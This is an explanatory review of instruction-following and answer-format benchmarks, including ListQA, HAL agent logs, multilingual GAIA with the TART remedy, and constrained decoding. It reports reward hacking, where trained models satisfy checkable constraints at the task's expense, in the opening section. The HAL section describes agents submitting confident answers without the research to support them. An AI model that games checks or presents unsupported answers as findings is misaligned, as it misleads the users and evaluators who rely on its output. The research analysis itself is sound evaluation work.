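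Pyatkin and colleagues give "only answer with yes or no" as an example of a constraint that users commonly add. This explicitly sets the answer type, but IFBench has no category for answer type. Its categories are counting, ratios, words, sentences, format, copying and a custom group.

They also found that training can make models put constraints before the task. When they rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for passing the checks, its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general reply quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. In their example, a model asked to write a tiramisu recipe without repeating a word tends, after this training, to obey the restriction at the recipe's expense. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) compared this training method with an alternative, CALIF, on IFBench prompts. CALIF's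 replies won 1,065 of 1,500 direct comparisons and lost 222.

Other benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge applies to each reply. *AdvancedIF* (2025) has 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by human experts, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) has 75 public prompts with 1,559 criteria. A rubric could easily include a criterion such as "names one of the two companies", but the usual AdvancedIF scores combine all criteria, so they would not show a failure on this one separately.

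*EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest successor to FollowRAG, a benchmark of 983 items in Chinese based on 491 real queries from company systems, with an average of 8.4 constraints per query. The passages contain irrelevant material, lack necessary information or contradict one another. The instructions cover the model's role, the form of the output and how to handle evidence, for example whether to cite sources or report a gap. None of the 12 kinds of constraint concerns answer type, and the "content" kind covers only word counts, keywords, and required openings and endings.

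On the items with irrelevant passages, the best of 13 models met 83.8% of the constraints but met all of them in only 26.8% of replies. The number of constraints explains most of this gap, even if none interferes with another. A model that independently meets each of 8.4 constraints with a probability of 0.838 will meet all of them about 23% of the time ($0.838^{8.4} \approx 0.23$), slightly below the observed rate. Miao and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a special difficulty with combining constraints.

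None of these benchmarks appears to report a separate score for answer type.

### Current scores

The leading models are close to the maximum score on IFEval. In June 2026, the highest score listed by LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, was 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B. IFBench scores are also rising toward the maximum. Leading models scored below 50% when the benchmark appeared in 2025, but Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page now lists Grok 4.3 first, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both with 82.9%.

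LIFT-Bench, which Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) introduced in *LIFT*, is a harder test. Models must write a document on a given topic. Most tasks come with an outline and attach each constraint to one section, such as "write this section in German". The others have no outline, and their constraints apply to the whole document. The score, which has a maximum of 1, also covers the required content, so a document that satisfies every formatting rule but contains nothing useful scores close to 0.

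| Model | With outline | Without outline | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

All eight models did worse on tasks without an outline, although those tasks had far fewer constraints. A model judges whether responses meet the content requirements, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators (an F1 of 0.73), so small differences between models mean little.

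These models are far stronger than the ones in the FollowRAG study, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 14 billion parameters. FollowRAG's low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well current systems follow instructions. But better scores on IFEval or IFBench don't show that models now give fewer answers of the wrong type, because neither benchmark checks whether the reply answers the question.

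## ListQA: choosing the shape of the answer, with and without reasoning

FollowRAG and its successors check verifiable constraints stated in the prompt. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) also tests whether a model can choose between a plain list and a list with details under each item, based only on the question. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ran eight models on it with and without extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Reasoning made all eight more accurate, but three got worse at producing the right kind of list.

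### Flat and nested lists

ListQA has 9,045 questions, each with three to ten correct items. Annotators wrote the questions from Wikipedia tables on subjects such as sport, film and politics, and a second person checked each one. A later audit of 481 questions found errors in eight.

A single-faceted question asks only for the items, as in "Which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022?" The answer should be a flat numbered list. A multi-faceted question also asks for details of each item. One example asks which award nominations *John Wick: Chapter 4* received for its stunts, who the recipient was and what the result was. The answer should be a nested list, with the recipient and result on separate lines under each award. The published averages imply that about 60% of the questions are single-faceted.

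The prompt shows both layouts and describes when to use each. It reserves the flat one for "simple questions with few constraints" that don't request details. This wording is a little unhelpful for questions that have several constraints but don't request details. An example is which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a particular award between 2010 and 2024, counting only songs on which he was both performer and choreographer.

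A program checks the format. Let $m$ be the number of numbered items in the reply. Let $d_j$ be 1 if item $j$ has details on lines of their own, each starting with an asterisk, and 0 otherwise. Let $e$ be 1 for a multi-faceted question and 0 for a single-faceted one. Then

$$\text{Format} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } m < 3 \\ \dfrac{1}{m}\displaystyle\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[d_j = e] & \text{if } m \geq 3, \end{cases}$$

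where $\mathbf{1}[d_j = e]$ is 1 if the two values are equal and 0 if they differ. The score is therefore the share of items with the right structure.

Factual accuracy has its own score, an F1 over items instead of words. A program pairs each item in the reply with the most similar item in the reference, and a model judge decides whether each pair matches. The judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of items.

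Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested how well 34 models from eight families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, answered from memory. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, had a factual score of 36.5%. When Claude Opus 4.6 received the relevant Wikipedia page, its score rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, so most of its errors came from not recalling the facts. The paper doesn't break down the format errors models made when given the page.

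Some models mostly used one layout regardless of the question. Ministral 3 14B scored 76.2% for format on single-faceted questions and 3.8% on multi-faceted ones, because it nearly always wrote flat lists. Qwen 3 Next 80B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 7.8% and 85.1%. A model that wrote a perfect flat list every time would get an overall format score of about 60%.

### Four kinds of format error

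Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran sort format errors into four types:

- Wrong facet type: the reply is a flat list when the question calls for a nested one, or the reverse.
- Too few elements: the list has only one or two items.
- No list: the reply is ordinary prose.
- Mixed facet type: some items have details under them and others do not.

One question asks which Academy Awards the film *All Quiet on the Western Front* had won as of 2024. The reference answer is a flat list of four awards: Best International Feature Film, Best Production Design, Best Cinematography and Best Original Score. Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B named all four, wrongly added Best Visual Effects, and put details under every award. Under the first, it wrote "Category: International Feature Film" and "Sub-Element: Germany". Both labels are placeholders from the nested layout in the prompt, so the model had filled in a template when the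 question needed only a flat list.

None of the five items was flat, so the format score was 0. Four of the five were correct and no correct answer was missing, which gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and a factual score of 2 × 0.8 / 1.8 ≈ 0.89. The much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B wrote a flat list of three wrong awards and scored 1 for format and 0 for facts.

The format score measures only the layout of the list, not the kind of thing it contains. Another question asks who made up the Midwest Regional Team at the 2018 NCAA basketball tournament, which colleges they came from and what their student status was. The reference lists six players, each with a status such as "Sophomore". Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed four college teams, beginning with the Kansas Jayhawks, and gave each the status "Undergraduate". The format score was a perfect 1, even though the answers were of the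 wrong type and the status was generic. With reasoning, the model listed players instead and named four of the six.

A different problem with the "too few elements" category is that it partly measures knowledge. When asked about award nominations for works by Dua Lipa, one model gave two of the four correct answers in the correct nested layout, but scored 0 for format because its list was too short.

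### Error rates with and without reasoning

The table shows the percentage of the 9,045 replies in each category, first without and then with extended reasoning. The first three models are closed, meaning outsiders can use them only through a company's service. The other five are open-weight models, which anyone can download.

| Model | No format error | Wrong facet | Too few | No list | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
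| GPT-5.4 mini | 63.9 → 60.1 | 21.8 → 17.8 | 14.0 → 21.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.2 → 0.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.2 → 70.2 | 9.3 → 18.5 | 13.4 → 9.8 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.4 → 66.7 | 7.5 → 16.2 | 12.1 → 12.4 | 1.5 → 4.4 | 1.5 → 0.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B | 81.2 → 95.1 | 5.9 → 4.2 | 6.6 → 0.5 | 4.6 → 0.1 | 1.6 → 0.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.9 → 74.9 | 14.4 → 3.7 | 29.0 → 11.8 | 2.0 → 9.5 | 0.7 → 0.0 |
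| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 49.8 → 90.0 | 26.0 → 9.0 | 20.2 → 0.7 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 3.5 → 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 70.3 → 95.3 | 14.1 → 4.5 | 11.7 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 2.6 → 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.4 → 85.8 | 19.8 → 10.7 | 11.0 → 0.3 | 2.8 → 0.8 | 11.0 → 2.4 |

All five open-weight models made fewer format errors with reasoning, and fewer wrong-facet errors in particular. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 made wrong-facet errors roughly twice as often with reasoning as without it. GPT-5.4 mini made fewer wrong-facet errors with reasoning, but more of its lists were too short.

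Meanwhile, the factual scores of all eight models rose, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 33.7% to 38.3% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 34.6% to 37.9%. Other research suggests that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes that writing down related facts first makes the right one easier to retrieve. Neither effect would help a model decide how to lay out a list, so it isn't surprising that accuracy and format can move in opposite directions.

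### Did the closed models over-elaborate?

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran suggest that reasoning leads the closed models to over-elaborate or restructure replies that were already well formed. The format scores for each type of question don't fit over-elaboration as the main cause, because we would then expect these models to add unwanted details to flat lists.

| Model | Format, single-faceted | Format, multi-faceted | Factual score, multi-faceted |
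|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.8 → 76.4 | 33.6 → 36.7 | 15.1 → 23.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5 → 86.8 | 82.2 → 46.2 | 21.6 → 25.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 → 69.0 | 84.8 → about 64 | 22.4 → 25.7 |

The figure of 64 follows from the model's overall score and its score on single-faceted questions.

With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash got better at flat lists and much worse at nested ones. Claude Opus 4.6 got worse at both, but lost about four times as many points on nested lists as on flat ones. Most of the new errors are therefore replies with too little structure for the program.

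The models seem to include the information even when they miss the structure. ListQA also measures the share of reference items and details that appear in the reply, whatever its layout. On multi-faceted questions, this share rose from 39.6% to 44.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 42.1% to 44.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It should have fallen if the models had often left details out.

The models probably wrote the details on the same line as the item, or marked them in a way the program didn't recognise. The judge's instructions accept "New England Patriots (2000 - 2019)" as a correct item with its dates, but the format check would treat it as flat because there is no separate line with an asterisk. Many of these wrong-facet errors may therefore be formatting errors, where the model gave the kind of answer the question asked for but laid it out differently. Confirming this would require checking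 the replies.

Without reasoning, Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B had the best format compliance of the eight models, and reasoning still improved it. This also fits poorly with the idea that reasoning disrupts replies that are already well structured. Closed models don't always have trouble with format when they reason, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can't run without reasoning, scored 97.7% for format at its low setting. The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the split either, because Claude Opus 4.6 lost the most despite a limit of 2,048 reasoning tokens.

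### Other tests of reasoning and instructions

Experiments from 2025 mostly found that reasoning made models worse at following instructions. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, told models to reason step by step before answering the prompts in IFEval. Thirteen of the 14 models met fewer constraints, and Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed, scoring 90.6% without reasoning and 90.2% with it, whether the prompt asked for the reasoning or the model used its built-in mode.

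Li and colleagues also read the replies and found that reasoning helped with some structural requirements, such as valid JSON, but that models also added explanations or translations that broke a rule. This is the kind of over-elaboration Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran describe.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, attached one to three constraints to each of 420 maths problems. The best of 23 reasoning models met all the constraints in only 50.71% of its replies. Compliance was lower when the reasoning was longer, although hard problems could cause both. The researchers therefore made a small model reason for longer on the same problems by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The share of constraints it met fell steadily as the number of additions rose from two to eight.

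Their explanation is that long reasoning puts more text between the instruction and the answer. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, the share of replies from Qwen3-32B that met all of them rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, while the share of correct solutions fell from 70.00% to 63.81%. Repeating an instruction also emphasises it, so the test doesn't show that distance alone was responsible.

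More recent results are mixed. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models, again using IFEval. With reasoning on, the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint fell by 0.55 to 3.52 points in five Qwen3 models. It rose in three of four Hunyuan models and stayed the same in the fourth. Although the average changes in the Qwen3 models were small, between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

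Which way a prompt switched depended partly on the constraint. Reasoning helped with what Senthil Kumar calls planning constraints, such as a total word count or a minimum number of highlighted sections. It hurt performance on precision constraints, such as a ban on commas, which a single stray character can break. To test whether longer answers were the cause, Senthil Kumar also compared only pairs of replies of similar length. The table shows the change in pass rate, in percentage points, for the Qwen3 models.

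| Constraints | All replies | Lengths within 30% | Within 20% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | +5.3 | +4.5 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| Precision | −8.5 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −2.3 |
| Neutral | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

Most of the loss on precision constraints disappears among replies of similar length, so over-elaboration is a better-supported explanation here than in ListQA. But matching replies by length also excludes those that reasoning changed most, and could make the remaining loss look too small.

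Senthil Kumar derived the grouping from the Qwen3 results, so a contrast between the groups is partly inevitable in those models. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test. They gained 10.6 to 20.1 points on planning constraints and lost 5.3 to 9.6 on precision constraints.

Senthil Kumar also measured how relevant the reasoning text was to each planning constraint. Relevance hardly predicted whether the answer met the constraint. It was highest in the 39 cases where a model met the constraint without reasoning but failed with it, so these failures don't appear to have happened simply because the reasoning text left out the constraint.

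*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the largest gains from reasoning. Its test spreads one to three program-checked constraints over a conversation of four to ten user turns, and the final reply must meet all of them. Reasoning raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6% and that of Qwen3.5 9B from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B went from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high effort. Xu and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the constraints and check them before it answers. In *CIFE* (2025), a test of constraints on computer code, models with reasoning also did better than their counterparts without it, though some comparisons were between different models.

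With reasoning, the same two Qwen 3.5 models improved on both ComplexIF and ListQA, while the older Qwen3 models did slightly worse on IFEval. Newer training may have taught models to use their reasoning to check instructions. The difference could also come from the benchmarks, which test different constraints. Nobody has run both generations on the same benchmark to separate the two explanations.

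### From lists to single answers

ListQA's separate scores would also help researchers study how reasoning affects single answers. If reasoning made a model find the right company more often but also reply "Yes" more often, its overall accuracy could stay the same. Scores for each type of question would reveal a model that replies yes or no to everything, just as they reveal Ministral 3 14B's habit of writing flat lists.

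ListQA's error rates don't carry over to questions such as "Did Netflix or Google report higher revenue?" Answering "Yes" instead of "Google" gives the wrong kind of item, whereas a wrong-facet error concerns the details attached to an item and how the model sets them out. ListQA's prompt also shows the model both permitted layouts, while the revenue question only implies what kind of answer is needed. Reasoning helped most with constraints that involve counting or coordinating parts of a long reply, which hardly matter when the answer is one name.

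The closest test of giving a single answer is IFEval's constraint "Answer with one of the following options". Senthil Kumar found almost no difference on it between models answering with and without reasoning. The prompt lists the options, so the model doesn't have to infer the answer type there either.

Reasoning may help prevent stray yes/no answers, because a model that reasons can work out which company earned more before it has to choose the first word of its answer. Reasoning led Gemini 2.5 Flash from teams to players on the basketball question, which is encouraging but only one example. Running the same model with and without reasoning on HotpotQA's name comparisons would test this directly.

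## Agents that break the task's answer instructions: HAL and multilingual GAIA

ListQA and IFEval test a single reply, but an agent may search the web or run code for dozens of steps before it answers. Its instructions come from the user, the benchmark, and the scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that turns a language model into an agent. Two studies have examined how agents lose or break answer instructions along the way. One reports violations in most failed tasks, but only part of that result concerns the form of the answer. The other traces some format errors to the agent's plan and tests a remedy.

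### What HAL counted as a violation

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), ran nine models on nine benchmarks and published the logs of all 21,730 runs. They then used GPT-5, through a tool called Docent, to search 1,634 transcripts from 36 model-scaffold pairs. They wrote a rubric for each kind of behaviour and had GPT-5 flag every transcript that matched it.

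The transcripts came from three benchmarks. In AssistantBench, agents answer questions that take several minutes of web browsing. In CORE-Bench, they rerun the code of published papers and report the results, and in SciCode, they write scientific programs. In AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, agents' final answers violated an explicit instruction on more than 60% of failed tasks.

| Benchmark | What the rubric flags | Failed tasks flagged | Successful tasks flagged |
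|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | an answer without the research to support it | 67.0% | 44.7% |
| CORE-Bench | wrong keys or data types in the results file | 62.8% | 28.1% |
| SciCode | anything but valid Python in the final code | 10.5% | 0.0% |

The AssistantBench rubric concerns the instruction against guessing, not the form of the answer. It describes answers "with" all the required research, but the accompanying example makes sense only if the word should be "without". In that example, an agent finds the closest bar and says it has wheelchair access without checking. In another log, GPT-4.1 had to find which of three trading cards had fallen most in price. It never found the highest price of one card, yet it submitted a name and a figure in tidy JSON. This is almost the reverse of answer-format misalignment, because the answer has the right form but lacks the evidence to support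 it.

In CORE-Bench, agents must write their results into a file under specified keys. The rubric flags a wrong key or a wrong data type, such as text where the task requires a number. Kapoor and colleagues do not count the two errors separately, although a wrong data type is close to a wrong answer type and a wrong key is only a formatting error.

### How far to trust the detector

The researchers read 49 of the AssistantBench flags and found that 87% were correct. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, largely agreed with GPT-5 on this rubric (kappa 0.82). If this precision is the same for failed tasks, the 67.0% falls to about 58%. Violations that the detector missed would raise the figure, but nobody measured how many there were. The calculation left out abstentions, so 67.0% is a share of failed answers, not of all failed tasks.

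For CORE-Bench, they hand-checked a different rubric, about whether agents verified their work, so the figure most relevant to answer form was not checked by hand. The precision on AssistantBench is a poor substitute because precision depends heavily on the rubric. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 look for faulty tasks in a customer-service benchmark, and its precision against their manual review was only 0.66.

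Another reason for doubt is that 28.1% of successful CORE-Bench runs were flagged. One would expect a file with wrong keys or data types to fail. Either the grader accepted many of these deviations or the detector reported violations that weren't there.

### Why the result does not show cause

The HAL paper says in its summary that agents often fail tasks "because they violate an explicit instruction", but it acknowledges in its limitations section that log analysis can't show whether correcting an error would have led to success or only to another error. To find out, the researchers would have had to save each run's state at the point of failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they could not afford.

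The published rates also answer a different question from the one a developer would ask. They give the probability of a violation among failed and successful runs, while a developer wants the probability of success with and without a violation. If $s$ is the overall success rate on CORE-Bench, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{violation}) = \frac{0.281\,s}{0.281\,s + 0.628\,(1 - s)}.$$

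Agents that verified their work on CORE-Bench succeeded in 30% of runs and the others in 26.5%, so $s$ lies between those values. If $s = 0.28$, about 15% of runs with a violation succeeded, compared with 43% of runs without one.

The gap is large, but failure can also cause the violation. If a paper's code crashes, the agent has no number to report and may write an apology in the field meant for one. Correcting the data type would not supply the missing result. Obstacles such as uninstallable packages affected 40.3% of failed CORE-Bench runs and 10.6% of successful ones, so such obstacles could account for a fair number of the flags.

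A high rate of errors among failed runs can be misleading. Tool errors, for example, occurred in 97.7% of failed SciCode runs, but also in every successful one. Kirgis and colleagues, several of whom worked on HAL, recommend first comparing rates between failed and successful runs, and making no causal claims without an experiment.

### Errors found later in HAL

Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recomputed parts of HAL from its published logs and found three errors. HAL's maintainers confirmed all three in October 2026. HAL had counted some model calls twice in its cost totals. On TAU-bench Airline, where agents handle flight bookings for simulated customers, it had graded only 51% of the episodes run with its general-purpose scaffold and recorded the others as failures. It had also stored the grader's actions as the agent's in 68% of that benchmark's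 records.

These errors do not affect the 60% result, because the rubrics do not use costs and the 1,634 transcripts contain no TAU-bench runs. But Liu did not recheck whether HAL had graded AssistantBench and CORE-Bench answers correctly.

In December 2025, the HAL team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that problems with eight CORE-Bench tasks had led the grader to reject valid answers, sometimes over tiny rounding differences. The team also removed a ninth task, which nobody could reproduce because a download link had stopped working. These corrections raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code scaffold from 78% to 95%.

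Some of the CORE-Bench runs that the log analysis counted as failures therefore probably had correct answers, although the models in it were weaker and would have produced fewer such answers. If those runs contained violations about as often as other successful runs, excluding them would raise the 62.8% figure slightly. An agent that scores 95% can fail few tasks because of violations, so the 2025 rate is weak evidence about current agents on this benchmark.

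### A blank string or a flag set to false

HAL's logs contain a well-documented case of conflicting instructions, one of the suspected causes of answers in the wrong form. AssistantBench's instructions require agents to return a blank string if they can't find the necessary information. HAL ran it with Browser-Use, a scaffold for controlling a web browser, in which an agent ends its run by filling in a text field and a true-or-false "success" flag. Browser-Use's instructions require agents to always return an answer, and to set the flag to false if the task did not succeed. AssistantBench's grader reads only the text.

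| What the agent submits | Rule it follows | How the grader treats it |
|---|---|---|
| blank text, success = true | the benchmark's | as an abstention |
| an explanation, success = false | the scaffold's | as an answer |
| an uncertain answer, success = false | the scaffold's | as an answer |

In one run, Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house with at least two bedrooms and two bathrooms sold on Prince Edward Island between June 2022 and May 2024. It found a 784-square-foot house, but the listings were dated 2025. On its last permitted step, it set the flag to false and wrote a long paragraph about what it could not confirm, which the grader took as its answer. GPT-4.1 failed to find a paintball hall near a karting track in Cologne and returned blank text with the flag set to true, which counted as an abstention.

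Kapoor and colleagues say that such mix-ups reduced both accuracy and precision, which here means the average score on the questions an agent attempted. HAL's *AssistantBench Leaderboard* has 33 tasks. Suppose an agent answers 20 of them, gets 10 right and tries to abstain on the other 13, so its precision is 10/20, or 50%. If the grader counts five of the abstentions as answers, precision falls to 10/25, or 40%. But accuracy stays at 10/33, because an abstention scores zero, as a wrong answer does.

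The benchmark's instruction not to guess lowers accuracy more directly. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.1, found the right information but withheld their answer because they weren't sure it was sufficient. Kapoor and colleagues argue that this kind of instruction belongs in the scaffold, not the task.

They publish two examples of the failed abstentions but don't report how many there were. The 67.0% doesn't include them, because the rubric flags a run only if the agent set "success" to true. In these cases the model reached a defensible conclusion and expressed it in a form that one of its two sets of instructions required. The fault lies in how the scaffold connects to the benchmark, and could be fixed with one line of code that submits blank text whenever "success" is false.

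### Five planning failures in multilingual GAIA

An agent can also lose instructions when it turns a request into a plan. Pahuja and colleagues studied this with GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. They used 165 tasks in 11 languages, adding six of the languages by machine translation. They mainly tested OWL, a system in which a planner splits the task into subtasks, a coordinator assigns them to specialised agents, and an answer agent writes the final reply.

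They define a planning failure as a mismatch between request and plan that would lead to a wrong result even if the agents carried out the plan perfectly. They derived five types of planning failure from 80 cases where the agent had succeeded in English but failed in a low-resource language, meaning one with little text on the web.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | The question concerns a paper on physics and society, but the plan names a paper on autonomous machines. |
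| Source | The question asks for the latest year written in an image. The plan searches the text of the web page, and the agent answers 2008 instead of 1927. |
| Temporal | The question compares a restaurant's menus of 22 March and 21 April 2021, but the plan uses 20 April. |
| Operation | The question asks who, in April 1977, was prime minister of the first place named in the Book of Esther. The plan looks for a prime minister in the Book of Esther. |
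| Answer format | The question asks for the usual American name of a type of locomotive. The agent answers "Berkshire 2-8-4 steam locomotive" instead of "Berkshire". |

In the other example of answer-format grounding failure, 116 given as 116000, the number is in the wrong form, whereas the locomotive answer only has extra words. Claude Opus 4.8, as judge, applied the five categories to 2,689 failures of three models in seven languages. Its instructions for the format category mostly describe correct answers with extra text, but also mention answers of the wrong type, such as a paragraph when the question asks for a number. The published counts do not separate these two kinds of failure.

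The judge could give each failure only one label, so some answers of the wrong form were counted in other categories. The question about the menus asked for a single dish, and the expected answer was "shrimp", but the agent listed six. Pahuja and colleagues present this as a temporal failure because the date error came first.

### Why the share falls in lower-resource languages

Pahuja and colleagues report that answer-format failures generally make up a smaller share of all failures in lower-resource languages. The table shows their combined counts for the three models, with 495 attempts per language. The last column, calculated from their counts and accuracy scores, shows the share of answers correct in substance that failed because of their form. It assumes that every answer labeled a format failure was correct in substance.

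| Language | Correct answers | Format failures | Share of all failures | Right findings lost to format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 161 | 48 | 14.5% | 23% |
| German | 143 | 59 | 16.9% | 29% |
| Arabic | 123 | 44 | 12.0% | 26% |
| Hindi | 130 | 52 | 14.5% | 29% |
| Kyrgyz | 91 | 57 | 14.3% | 39% |
| Yoruba | 42 | 40 | 8.9% | 49% |
| Igbo | 53 | 34 | 7.8% | 39% |

Format failures make up a fairly steady share of all failures from English to Kyrgyz. Their share drops only in Yoruba and Igbo, where other errors displace them. Operation failures, for instance, rise from 10% of failures in English to 60% in Igbo. An agent that misunderstands the question rarely finds a right answer that it could then put in the wrong format. When agents did find the right answer, they gave it in the wrong format more often in the three lowest-resource languages than in English.

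The labels are reasonably reliable, but the human check was weak. Annotators confirmed 18 of 21 format labels, all for Mistral Large 3, and they saw the judge's verdict before giving their own.

### TART: writing down the requirements first

The remedy, Taxonomy-guided Actionable Task Representation (TART), has a model summarise the request in a fixed set of fields before any planning starts. For the question about Netflix and Google, the summary might look like this:

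```json
{
  "entities": ["Netflix", "Google"],
  "time_constraint": "2023",
  "source_constraint": [],
  "attachment_type": "none",
  "operations": ["retrieve", "compare"],
  "answer_type": "name"
}
```

The answer type must be a number, string, list, time, name, boolean (yes or no) or unknown. This separates "name" from "boolean" before the agent has read any evidence, the same distinction that the classifiers in older HotpotQA readers made. These types would not rule out every generic label. The model also doesn't always use the permitted values. One published summary gives the answer type as "date", which schema-forced output would have prevented.

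The planner receives the summary with the original question, and the later agents see the summary too. In the locomotive example, the original plan ended with an instruction to include the spreadsheet's own term and cite sources, so the answer agent was following its plan when it wrote too much. With TART, the last subtask was to give only a single name, and the agent answered "Berkshire".

With GPT-5-mini, TART raised mean EM over the 11 languages from 0.249 to 0.305. Scores rose in ten languages and fell in Russian by 0.6 percentage points, or one task. Over seven languages, mean EM rose from 0.196 to 0.255 with Mistral Large 3 and from 0.199 to 0.235 with Qwen3-VL. TART also helped both models on MULTITAT, a set of questions about tables and text. On GAIA's hardest tasks, it made no difference on average.

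When Pahuja and colleagues ran TART a second time with GPT-5-mini, they again found a gain (4.7 points). But their table compares both runs with the same baseline scores, so a baseline that was low by chance would inflate both gains. Scores for a single language differed by up to 5.5 points between the two TART runs.

The summary is always in English, so part of the gain could come from translating the key terms. Translation can't explain all of it, because English questions also improved, by 4.9 points with GPT-5-mini and 9.7 with Mistral Large 3. The study didn't test an equally long summary in ordinary prose, which would show whether the fixed fields matter or whether restating the question is enough.

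### What the ablation isolates

To see which fields helped, Pahuja and colleagues added them in stages, using GPT-5-mini and five languages.

| Setting | Fields included | Mean EM |
|---|---|---|
| Input | entities, time, source | 0.233 |
| Input and operations | the above, plus operations | 0.256 |
| Full | the above, plus answer type and attachment type | 0.287 |

The last step brought the largest gain, 3.1 points, or about 26 more correct answers out of 825. This gain may not come from the answer type alone because, going by the schema, the step also adds the attachment type, which tells the agent whether to look in an image, a table or some other file. In the example with the year in the image, the attachment type helped the agent find the right evidence but had no bearing on the form of its answer.

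The middle setting already contains some information about the output, because one of its permitted operations is "format", defined as putting the final answer into the requested shape. The 3.1 points could therefore understate the value of specifying the output. They could also overstate the effect of the answer-type field, because of the attachment type.

The judge labelled only the baseline failures, so it is unknown how many format failures remained with TART. In the seven languages the judge covered, GPT-5-mini had 159 format failures in 1,155 baseline attempts. Correcting all of them would have added 13.8 points, while TART gained 7.4 points in those languages. Better formatting could therefore account for all of the improvement or very little of it. Removing only the answer-type field from the full version of TART and labelling the failures again would show how much that field contributes.

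## Fixing the form: constrained output, reflection and repair

TART adds the expected answer type to an agent's instructions, but the agent can still ignore it. Constrained decoding is stricter because it lets a model produce only tokens that a grammar or schema permits. Other remedies come after the model has answered, and either have it reflect on its mistake or repair the failed run. Most of these remedies deal with surface format and would not correct a "Yes" given to a question that asks for a name.

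### Masking one token at a time

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Constrained decoding adds some steps before the software picks one:

1. The software compares the text so far with the schema and works out which tokens could follow.
2. It sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, which is called masking.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.
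4. It picks a token and starts again, until the output is complete.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write steps 2 and 3 as

$$P_C(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t}) = \frac{P(s_t \mid x, R, s_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C(s_{<t})]}{Z_t},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $R$ the model's reasoning, $s_{<t}$ the answer so far and $V_C$ the set of permitted tokens. $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens.

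A small schema for the question about Netflix and Google could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {"answer": {"type": "string"}},
  "required": ["answer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output has to start with an opening brace, so the model can't begin with "Based on the reports". The key "answer", a colon and a quotation mark must follow. But the schema allows any text between the quotation marks, so `{"answer": "Yes"}` is valid even though the question asks for a company.

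The developer can rule that out by replacing `{"type": "string"}` with a fixed list of names, `{"enum": ["Netflix", "Google"]}`. The mask then removes every token that doesn't continue one of the two names. The table shows the effect on the first word of the answer, using invented probabilities and treating each word as one token.

| First word | Without a mask | Text field | List of names |
|---|---|---|---|
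| Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Google | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
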